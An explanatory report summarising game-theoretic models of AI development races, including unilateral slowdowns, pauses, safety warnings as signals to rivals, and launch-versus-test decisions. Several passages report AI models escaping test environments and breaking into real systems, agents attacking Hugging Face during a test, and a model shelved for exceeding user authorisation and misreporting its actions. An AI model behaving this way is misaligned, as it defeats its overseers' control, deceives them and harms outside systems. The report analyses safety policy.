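A leading firm can also slow down alone, without an agreement or rule that binds its rivals. Whether this reduces overall danger depends on whether its own systems become safer, how its rivals respond and who is ahead afterwards. A leader might make its own work much safer but still increase overall danger if a less careful rival catches up.

### Whether waiting makes the leader's own systems safer

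*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger from a firm's systems into two parts. State hazard comes from having a powerful system in use and adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability the firm adds, however long that takes. Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it would increase the danger if the firm learned nothing in the extra time.

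The firm benefits from waiting by gaining safety knowledge. In Gan's calibration, a month of learning removes about 8% of all future hazard. The table applies Gan's formulas to a leader that pauses for one month during the 18-month takeoff period. It leaves out the extra computing power the leader would gain during the pause.

| Pause begins | Cumulative hazard still to come | Removed by a month of learning | Added by a month of exposure |
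|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

An early pause adds almost no exposure. By month 17, the leader's systems are so dangerous that running them for another month adds more than three times as much hazard as the learning removes. In this calibration, a leader that waits to pause until its own systems alarm it has waited too long. A real firm could also take its most dangerous system out of use, which the model does not allow.

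Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, though its productivity could determine whether a leader has enough time. Gan considers a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe close to the 1% that the AI Futures Project proposed as an example. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable system in the calibration would pose 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. This would take about 17 months even if the firm put all its computing power into safety.

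The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures the leader has 30 months, the 18-month takeoff period plus a year's delay, in which it must also develop the systems. Gan calculates that the leader cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the calibration.

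As computing power grows, a firm that starts late needs a smaller share of its computing power to do the same research. A firm's computing power quadruples during a year spent on safety, so it can run its original research programme a year late with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the difference for more safety research.

### What one firm's restraint achieves

A leader's systems are only part of the danger if other firms run dangerous systems too. Gan calculates what happens when one of three evenly matched firms cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the share a common rule would set for every firm, and the other two choose their best responses.

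| Research share of the restrained firm | Research share of each rival | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three firms adopted the same share | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Most of the fall in risk from 75% to 57% comes from the restrained firm's own systems. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would be 61% if its rivals had stayed at 50%, so the rivals' response accounts for about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

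When one of three firms slows down, it achieves less than a third of the benefit of all three slowing, partly because of how the risks combine. If the others do not react, each firm that slows to 0.06% multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.56. The first firm raises it from 25% to 39%, the second to 61% and the third to 94%, so each adds more percentage points than the one before. People who judge the first firm's slowdown by its immediate effect will therefore underestimate what it could contribute to a wider slowdown.

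That first firm arrives after 69 months, while its rivals arrive after about 20, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. According to Gan's payoff formula, the value of its position falls by about a fifth, even though it is now more likely to survive. Each rival's position more than doubles in value because the industry is safer and one competitor is weaker.

### When a rival slows and when it speeds up

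Gan's three firms are level, and their prize is three times their retained stake. Firms in other positions can respond differently. To see how, take a rival with a chance $p$ of winning. In Gan's payoff, the leader's speed affects the rival's own choice of speed only through $p$. The rival's gain from better odds, if it arrives a month earlier, is again

$$\kappa\,\frac{\Pi p(1-p)}{B+\Pi p}$$

When the leader slows down, $p$ rises. The rival then has less reason to hurry if this expression falls as $p$ rises, and more reason if it grows. Differentiating the fraction gives a numerator of

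$$\Pi\left[(1-2p)(B+\Pi p)-\Pi p(1-p)\right]=\Pi\left[B(1-2p)-\Pi p^2\right]$$

while the denominator is always positive. The rival therefore slows down if

$$\Pi p^2 > B(1-2p)$$

and speeds up if the inequality points the other way.

A rival with even odds always slows, because $1-2p$ is then zero. If the rival has a 10% chance of winning and a prize three times its stake, the left-hand side is $0.03B$ and the right-hand side is $0.8B$, so it speeds up. The last column shows how much of its expected payoff each rival loses, through worse odds, by taking one more month:

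| Rival | Its chance of winning before and after the leader slows | Cost of a month's delay before and after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, prize three times the stake | 50% → 60% | 2.3% → 1.9% | Slows |
| Outsider, prize three times the stake | 10% → 15% | 1.6% → 2.0% | Speeds up |
| Outsider with no retained stake | 10% → 15% | 6.8% → 6.4% | Slows |

The outsider in the second row was hardly competing for the prize, because it had little chance of winning and a business to protect. The leader's slowdown gives it a reason to compete. The outsider in the third row was already desperate, but a better chance of winning gives it something to lose, so it becomes slightly more careful. Its speed might not change, though, because such a firm would still be at the 95% limit on research in Gan's calibration.

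A rival switches from speeding up to slowing down when its chance of winning passes a threshold, which is 41% if its prize equals its stake, 33% if the prize is three times the stake and 25% if it is eight times. Gan's three evenly matched firms are exactly at this threshold, so a tiny slowdown by one would not change the others' speed. In the earlier table, the other two slow to 35% because one firm's drastic cut in speed raises each of their chances to about 49%, well above the threshold.

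A leader with a head start can therefore give its rivals more reason to hurry by slowing a little than by slowing a lot. Suppose the leader is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, and each rival's prize is three times its stake. Each rival has a 22.5% chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces its expected payoff by 2.34%. If the leader gives up its lead, that loss rises to 2.50%. If the leader drops out, each rival has a 50% chance of winning and the loss falls to 2.25%.

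These responses depend only on the odds of winning. The experiments with people and language models did not test the formula, because none had a leader announce that it would slow down.

### A commitment that rivals believe

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. If one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). All the firms may end up better off. In their abstract, the economists claim only that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

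Gan's condition suggests when a firm might benefit from committing to slow down. A racing firm has already chosen the speed that suits it best, so going slightly slower barely reduces its expected payoff. It gains a safer industry and better odds of winning if its rivals respond by slowing down, and loses on both counts if they speed up. Among three evenly matched firms, a small commitment therefore helps the firm when the prize is more than three times the retained stake and hurts it when the prize is less. For the commitment to help, it must be credible, and the rivals must be firms that slow down when their chances improve.

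*Racing to the Precipice* shows how a commitment can fail even when everyone believes it. In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.4, enmity was 0.8 and the leader had to cut its safety to 0.5 to stay in front, which meant a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader commits to a safety level of 0.8 instead, the laggard can win with a safety level of almost 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If the leader commits to complete safety, the laggard wins with almost 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

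This race becomes safer if the leading firm commits fully to safety, because that lets a less hurried laggard win. A partial commitment makes the race more dangerous. The leader is unlikely to make either commitment. A full one reduces its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.12, because it gets only a fifth of the value of success when the laggard wins.

### Waiting for the laggard

The leader in those models cannot change its choice after seeing what the laggard does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows such changes and lets each firm choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold is the level of capability that people currently know how to handle, and it rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If that firm pauses, the danger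 lasts until the threshold catches up with it.

The race has no finish line, and a firm benefits from a lead for as long as the lead lasts. A firm with capability $A$ whose rival has capability $A'$ earns profits at the rate $e^{\alpha A-\beta A'}$, which rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

In the equilibrium with restraint, the laggard always races. The leader may wait for it, either by pausing or by advancing at the speed of the threshold. Once the laggard has caught up and the threshold has reached them, both firms advance at speed $g$. The laggard's racing adds no danger, because the more advanced firm determines the risk. It also shortens the leader's wait, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the leader would be less willing to wait for a slower rival.

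Whether this works depends on how dangerous it is to outrun the threshold. Suppose for simplicity that the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$. If both firms race instead of advancing with the threshold, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the rival races whatever happens, a firm that slows down gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth, because only its own capability suffers. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, these two limits are 0.5 and 1:

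| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria | What the leader gains by slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; lasting joint restraint is impossible | Nothing, since even joint restraint pays less than a joint race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and restraint | A benefit only if the laggard will slow down after catching up |
| Above 1 | Restraint; permanent racing is not an equilibrium | A benefit from slowing for a while, even if the laggard never does |

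The limits are $(1-g)\beta$ apart, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with the same discount rate of 3 and the same danger, which grows with the distance above the threshold. For a race that starts at the threshold, this danger has the same effect as a constant hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of the laggard. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the laggard gains 0.5 per unit of time and catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profits stay level because the gain from its own progress cancels the loss from the laggard's.

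| What the leader does | What the laggard does after catching up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | It never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows until the laggard catches up, then races | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slows until the laggard catches up, then keeps to the threshold | Keeps to the threshold | 0.3699 |

The first two payoffs come from the paper, and the third follows from its formulas. Against a rival that never slows, the leader gives up its whole lead for a short period of safety, and it would do slightly better by racing. If the laggard will show restraint after catching up, the same slowdown gives the leader a higher payoff than racing. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the laggard to do once the leader has nothing left to bargain with.

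With these numbers, the leader does better by slowing at once than by racing forever only if its lead is smaller than about 0.29. A larger lead takes longer to give up, and the leader forgoes growth while it waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns income from its lead but has to give the lead up before its rival will cooperate. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a large lead lets the leader take more care over safety. A leader far above Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold may also prefer to keep racing, because it would have to wait too long in danger for the threshold to catch up.

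Faster safety progress favours restraint because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium. Nobody knows which range describes AI companies. Hassabis and Amodei's conditional support for a pause fits the middle range, but it doesn't commit either company to anything.

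In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find a stronger response from the rival. In their model, the danger comes only from developing the technology, and a firm that stops can't restart. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3% but carry a 4% risk of losing them. If its rival had just stopped at the same level, the firm would stop too. Each firm knows this, so either can end the race by stopping. The argument requires each firm to notice immediately when the other stops and to trust the other to act rationally. It is weaker when firms conceal their progress.

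The two firms in that model start even. If a real leader stopped while it was ahead, a laggard could probably advance to the leader's level without creating new danger, because the leader would already have shown that level to be survivable. The leader could at most hope that the laggard would stop there.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

A leader may want to pause even if it knows that the laggard will race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues call this case Subversion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states decide once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything of economic value.

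If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the capability gap and $\sigma$ measures technological uncertainty. With a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader's chance is 88% and the laggard's is 12%. A state that races lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85, so its victory brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. In return it gains 0.15 in the contest. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, this multiplies the laggard's odds by $e^{0.15/0.1}$, or about 4.5, and its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%.

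Suppose that a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth nothing and a catastrophe costs each state 2. The formulas then give these expected payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would make its victory more dangerous. The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does. When the laggard races, the leader's pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because the laggard wins only 38% of the time and causes a catastrophe in 15% of those cases. The pause also lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62%.

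With this gap, Subversion occurs if a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. If neither state leads, Subversion does not occur. In that case, if a catastrophe would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise.

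Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control of AI is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, statements by researchers and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. In the example above, though, the leader already pauses at a cost of 1.4, and only an increase in the laggard's fear could produce a joint pause. Evidence about the leader's public or government therefore does little to show whether the laggard would join.

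The word "pause" is misleading. A leader that pauses in this model still wins 62% of the time, so it resembles a state that develops AI more slowly and carefully. A leader that really stopped would eventually lose to anyone who carried on. In the model, the leader also cannot start again when it sees the laggard racing, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change in a longer game, or in one where the loser goes on to build its own system.

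### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A leader that stops completely has more time before it is caught than its lead suggests if the follower depends on copying it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a leading country and a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion therefore slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy.

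Take a leader that is 6 points ahead while both countries gain 1 point a month, so the follower is six months behind. Of its 1 point, 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. The leader then halts:

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

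The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. If $a$ is the speed of its own research, $\delta$ the fraction of the gap that it copies each month and $G$ the gap at the start, it catches up after

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Gan's full calibration, in which research speeds up over time, also gives 12 months for a follower that starts six months behind. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the outset. Nobody has measured this share. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year, so the 12 months are an assumption of the calibration, and the fading of diffusion explains how they could be right.

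For two companies in the same country, 12 months is probably too long. Gan calculates that a rival six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone. It would need less than six months because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. The length of a safe pause therefore depends on how the rival makes progress as well as on how far behind it is.

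A leader that slows down without halting stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match this by devoting about 0.86% of its computing power to capability research. If a common rule set this share at 0.06% for American firms, the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

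Barely keeping the lead offers little protection. At a research share of 0.85%, the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period just as the follower catches up, almost four years after the start. For much of that time, two countries run similarly dangerous systems.

### Slowing down too late

The follower's systems can also cause a catastrophe, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. The table shows how the leader's policy changes the total risk while the follower races. In the first three columns of results, whichever country finishes the takeoff period first ends the danger from the other, for instance by using its AI to stop the other's project. In the last column, the follower continues until it finishes too.

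| Leader's policy | Catastrophe starts with the leader | Catastrophe starts with the follower | Total | Total if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause at the start, research computing power moved to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power moved to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
| 5% capability research and 25% safety research throughout | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
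| 25% safety research, taken from customers, with no slowdown | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |

When Gan considers the leader alone, a limit on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that only older models may help with research lowers it to 68%. With a follower in the race, the limit raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule raises it to 87%.

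Both policies slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when its systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The delay adds months of risk from the leader's own systems. It also lets the follower almost catch up, which creates a second danger because the follower's systems are just as capable and less well understood. A pause at the start avoids both problems, because the systems are still fairly safe and the leader can finish before the follower catches up.

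How the leader uses the freed computing power matters almost as much as the timing. A year's pause leaves a 29% risk if the computing power goes to safety research and 71% if it goes to customers. In the second case, the follower also overtakes the leader. The leader can also reduce the risk to 57% without slowing down or losing any of its lead if it moves computing power from customers to safety.

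These benefits shrink if the follower's systems remain dangerous after the leader succeeds. Even the best-timed pause then lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. To lower it much further, the leader would also have to make the follower's systems safer. If the follower did its own safety research as productively as the leader does at full speed, the risk with the pause would be 62%. If it instead kept its slower programme but adopted half of what the leader learned about safety, the risk would be 47%.

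## What rivals learn from a leader's launches, warnings and delays

Rivals learn about a leading firm when it launches a product, publishes a warning or postpones a release. An action is a signal if others can infer from it something that only the actor knows. In most of the previous section's models, each firm knew how capable and dangerous its rival's systems were. Real firms know much less and have to guess from what they can see. A delay might mean that a firm is careful, that its new system is alarmingly capable, or that the system does not work.

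### A warning with two audiences

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the software. Competitors also learned from the disclosure that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. Ding (2026) starts from this case in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* and models the choice a laboratory faces before publishing such a warning.

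Suppose laboratory A has tested its latest system. It knows whether the test proved a dangerous capability and whether its research has reached an important milestone. Its competitor, laboratory B, knows neither. If A issues a warning, it proves the danger without disclosing whether it has reached the milestone. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so B can infer that A is more likely to have reached it. B then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

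In Ding's numerical example, B gains 10 from speeding up if A has reached the milestone, because B can still catch up and win customers it would otherwise lose. If A has not reached it, B gains nothing. B gives up 3 to speed up, and expects to lose another 3 to accidents once it knows that the danger is real. B therefore speeds up after a warning if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A has reached the milestone. In the example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding have reached it.

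A's benefit from publishing is $b$, which consists of the accident losses that defenders spare it and any outside reward. Publishing costs $k$, which varies from case to case between 0 and 12. If B responds to a warning by speeding up with probability $x$, A publishes when

$$k \le b - Kx$$

where $K$ is the harm that A suffers if B speeds up. It is 3 for a laboratory that has reached the milestone and 1 for any other, since an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. Advanced laboratories therefore keep dangerous findings to themselves more often.

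Suppose $b$ is 4. If B never sped up after a warning, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones, and B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced laboratories would publish only when it cost them less than 1, and the others when it cost them less than 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and B would prefer its planned pace. In equilibrium, B speeds up after 61% of warnings, which keeps the advanced share at exactly 60%, where B is indifferent between speeding up and keeping its planned pace.

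If only half of the laboratories with dangerous findings had reached the milestone, B would never speed up, because a warning would mainly make rushing look more dangerous. Ding also assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were too large, evidence of A's progress would discourage B, as in the patent races where firms that fall behind drop out. A warning is therefore most likely to speed up a race when the firms are close together.

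### Why paying for warnings can backfire

A government that wants more warnings might pay for them. In the example, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while B's decision to speed up raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces the danger on average if B speeds up less than 75% of the time. Ding's formulas give these results for different subsidies:

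| Subsidy | Dangerous findings published | Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 60% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 13% | 60% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 60% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 61% | 100% | +0.077 |

The changes in risk are small because only a fifth of all projects produce a dangerous finding, and laboratories publish few of those. A larger subsidy persuades more of the advanced laboratories to publish, which gives B a better reason to speed up after a warning. B then speeds up more often, until enough advanced laboratories stop publishing again. An official who checked only whether the warnings were true and who sent them would see almost no change between the rows, although competition had become much fiercer.

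Without a subsidy, a warning always lowers the expected risk in this model. A laboratory whose only reward is a lower chance of an accident must spend resources to publish and may then face a faster rival, so it publishes only if the defenders' work reduces the risk by more than the warning adds. If the laboratory also benefits in another way, such as through publicity, a warning is no longer guaranteed to lower the risk. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic had a reason to publish even if the warning made the race more dangerous.

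The best subsidy also gets smaller as the laboratory's potential loss from an accident grows. That loss is 25 in the example, and if it were above 140, any subsidy would raise the risk. A company that would lose a lot in an accident already has good reason to warn defenders, so a subsidy would do more for a start-up with little to lose.

Confidential reporting works better than a large subsidy here. In this scenario, laboratories can also report to a smaller group of defenders without B finding out, and a confidential report lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3. With the subsidy of 3.25, a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. B then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 points.

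Compulsory reporting can raise or lower accident risk, depending on who reads the reports. If a law forced every laboratory to publish its dangerous findings, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would always speed up. By the same formulas, accident risk would rise by 0.2 points. If the law instead required laboratories to report confidentially to the smaller group of defenders, risk would fall by 0.4 points.

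The Mythos disclosure only partly fits the game-theoretic model, because Anthropic also published summaries of Mythos's test results, so competitors had less need to infer its capabilities. A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted cybersecurity specialists access to its models. However, it had started the programme in February, and giving defenders wider access is not the same as speeding up research. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

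There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of other people's progress. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But the rumours did not include a safety warning, so this episode does not show how OpenAI would respond to one.

### Launching now or testing first

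Rivals learn more from a launch than from a warning, because they can watch what happens when people use the product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two identical firms that choose between launching an AI system now and first testing it privately, though the test may miss a fault. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes an accident that costs the firm $L$, and the firm then withdraws it.

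A firm that launches a safe system before its rival keeps more than half of the market, a share $s$, when the rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this first-mover advantage. Early users supply data that improve the model, a firm can use its best model to develop the next one, and customers find switching a nuisance.

Let $d$ be the chance that a system is unsafe. The expected first-period profit of a lone launch is $E = (1-d) - dL$. The interesting case is a negative $E$, when launching early loses money at first. If tests are perfect and both periods count equally, a firm gains this much by launching early while its rival waits:

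$$E + \left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)M$$

Here $M$ is the chance that both systems are safe. If the rival launches too, the two firms share the first-period loss and $E$ becomes $E/2$. A firm therefore has more reason to launch early when it expects its rival to do the same, which Choi and colleagues call the fear of missing out.

### Why similar technologies make a race to the bottom more likely

The chance that both systems are safe depends on how similar they are. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their risks, from 0 for independent systems to 1 for systems that are always safe or unsafe together, then

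$$M = (1-d)(1-d+\rho d)$$

Suppose that 20% of systems are unsafe, an accident costs 5 and the first firm keeps 80% of the market. $E$ is then −0.2. For independent systems $M$ is 0.64, and the head start is worth 0.19, slightly less than the loss. For systems with identical risks $M$ is 0.8, and the head start is worth 0.24. The expected payoff of each firm is:

| | Both test first | One launches early | Both launch early |
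|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 0.48 | 0.47 for the launcher, 0.29 for the other | 0.38 |
| Identical risks | 0.40 | 0.44 for the launcher, 0.16 for the other | 0.30 |

With independent risks, both firms test first if each trusts the other to do so, and both launch early if neither does. With identical risks, launching early is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms launch early and each gets a payoff of 0.30. Each would have got 0.40 if both had tested first.

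The similarity of the firms' risks matters because a head start helps only if the rival also has a safe product. When risks are independent, there is a 20% chance that the rival of a firm with a safe system has an unsafe one, which leaves the safe firm the whole market even if it launched late, whereas with identical risks it always faces a competitor. If the first firm to launch kept only 60% of the market, both firms would test before launching in either row.

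Incidents in the summer of 2026 suggest that the risks of leading AI models are correlated. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments, and some broke into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The companies use similar methods, and open weights and distillation probably make their models more alike. But the incidents could also have resulted from similar mistakes in how the companies set up their tests.

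### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Similar technologies also give a firm a reason to wait, because a rival's launch may reveal whether its own system is safe. Suppose the risks are identical, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. The payoffs are then:

| Chance that the technology is unsafe | Both test first | One launches early | Both launch early |
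|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.28 for the launcher, 0.32 for the other | 0.30 |
| 22% | 0.19 | 0.15 for the launcher, 0.31 for the other | 0.23 |

At 20%, one firm launches while the other watches and earns more than the launcher. At 22%, neither launches, although a single launch would raise their combined profit from 0.38 to 0.46. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it does not necessarily hurt anyone besides the firms. They find that when an accident would do great harm to society, it is usually best for nobody to launch early.

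If the technologies differ, a firm learns less from its rival's launch. Take a firm that started with a 20% chance of having an unsafe system and whose own test, which catches 80% of faults, found nothing. The remaining chance that its system is unsafe depends on what happened to the rival:

| Correlation between the risks | Rival's system proved safe | Rival's system proved unsafe |
|---|---|---|
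| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

With an accident cost of 5, the firm launches if the chance that its system is unsafe is below 17%. At a correlation of 0.5, a rival's accident stops the launch even though the firm's own test was clean. With independent risks, the firm relies on its own test and has no reason to wait for rivals. Different technologies therefore weaken both the incentive to launch first and the incentive to wait while a rival takes the risk. They also raise the chance that at least one firm has an unsafe system, from 20% for two systems with identical risks to 36% for two with independent risks.

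Choi and colleagues keep their firms identical, but a difference in liability would help determine which firm launches first. In the 20% row above, suppose one firm would lose only 3 in an accident, perhaps because it is too small to pay for all the damage. That firm expects to profit from launching at once, so it launches whatever its rival does. Its rival, which would lose 5, waits and learns from the result. A large company can therefore benefit from a start-up's recklessness, provided the accident leaves the large company unharmed and the start-up can withdraw its product. Neither condition would hold in a catastrophe that wiped out every firm.

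### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm that tests an AI model for longer also keeps it hidden from rivals for longer. Fudenberg and Koh examine how this affects pacing, in which both firms advance no faster than safety knowledge allows. In this version of their game-theoretic model, new capabilities stay inside the firm for a fixed time, the deployment lag, before they earn money, create danger and become visible. A firm can cheat by racing in secret until the lag has passed, when its rival notices and starts racing too.

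With the previous section's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately and 0.42 if it never does. Cheating therefore pays if the lag is long enough. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's condition gives the longest lag at which the firms can still pace themselves:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
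|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, but the laggard in the previous section needed 0.2 of them to close a gap of 0.1. When the danger is low, the firms race even if they can see everything. When it is high, a firm would not gain by racing while its rival keeps pacing itself, even if the rival never noticed. Secrecy matters at intermediate levels of danger, where a smaller danger means each firm has to learn sooner what the other has built to keep them from racing.

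Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the lag. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given such access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and to SecureBio and Accenture. Such access would help to sustain pacing only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw. The model also assumes that a system is harmless until the firm deploys it, but the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so hidden progress can be dangerous in itself.

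Ding's result and Fudenberg and Koh's seem opposed because they concern different news. In Ding's model, a rival speeds up when it learns of progress because it discovers that it is behind in a race already under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two level firms are both holding back, and openness lets each see that the other has not moved ahead.

### How rivals could interpret a cancelled launch

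In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in October and could carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised and reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

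A competitor could draw several conclusions from this, and the models suggest a different response to each:

| What a rival might conclude | Likely response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI can build agents that work longer without help | Speed up, if it can still catch up |
| Training more capable agents makes them harder to control | Test for longer, if its own methods are similar |
| OpenAI will have no new flagship model in October | Launch sooner to win customers |
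| OpenAI will give up income for safety | Slow down, if it was waiting for a sign that others would |

The last conclusion depends on how a less careful company would have behaved. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is careful. It also thinks a careful company would shelve such a model 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. After the cancellation, the rival should raise its estimate of the chance that OpenAI is careful to 80%. But customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a careless company might well have shelved it too. If a careless company would have done so 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to 57%.

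Rivals also learn little about OpenAI's speed from a cancelled launch. The company could still use what it had learned from training the model, and it soon had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a company holds back a release but continues its research at full speed, it widens the gap between what it has and what others can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider gap makes mutual restraint harder at intermediate levels of danger.

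On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the release of a frontier model by six weeks because its tools for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. The company had also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring. He said the release could slip further if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Restricting internal use slows a company's research as well as reducing its sales, so it is stronger evidence of restraint than a late launch alone. But rivals have only Anthropic's word for this unless its evaluators confirm it.

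CyberScoop interprets the delay as an attempt to nudge other companies to call for a larger halt, but adds that Anthropic does not intend to stand by while competitors overtake it. Rivals could take the delay as an offer of joint restraint or as a warning that Anthropic will not wait long.

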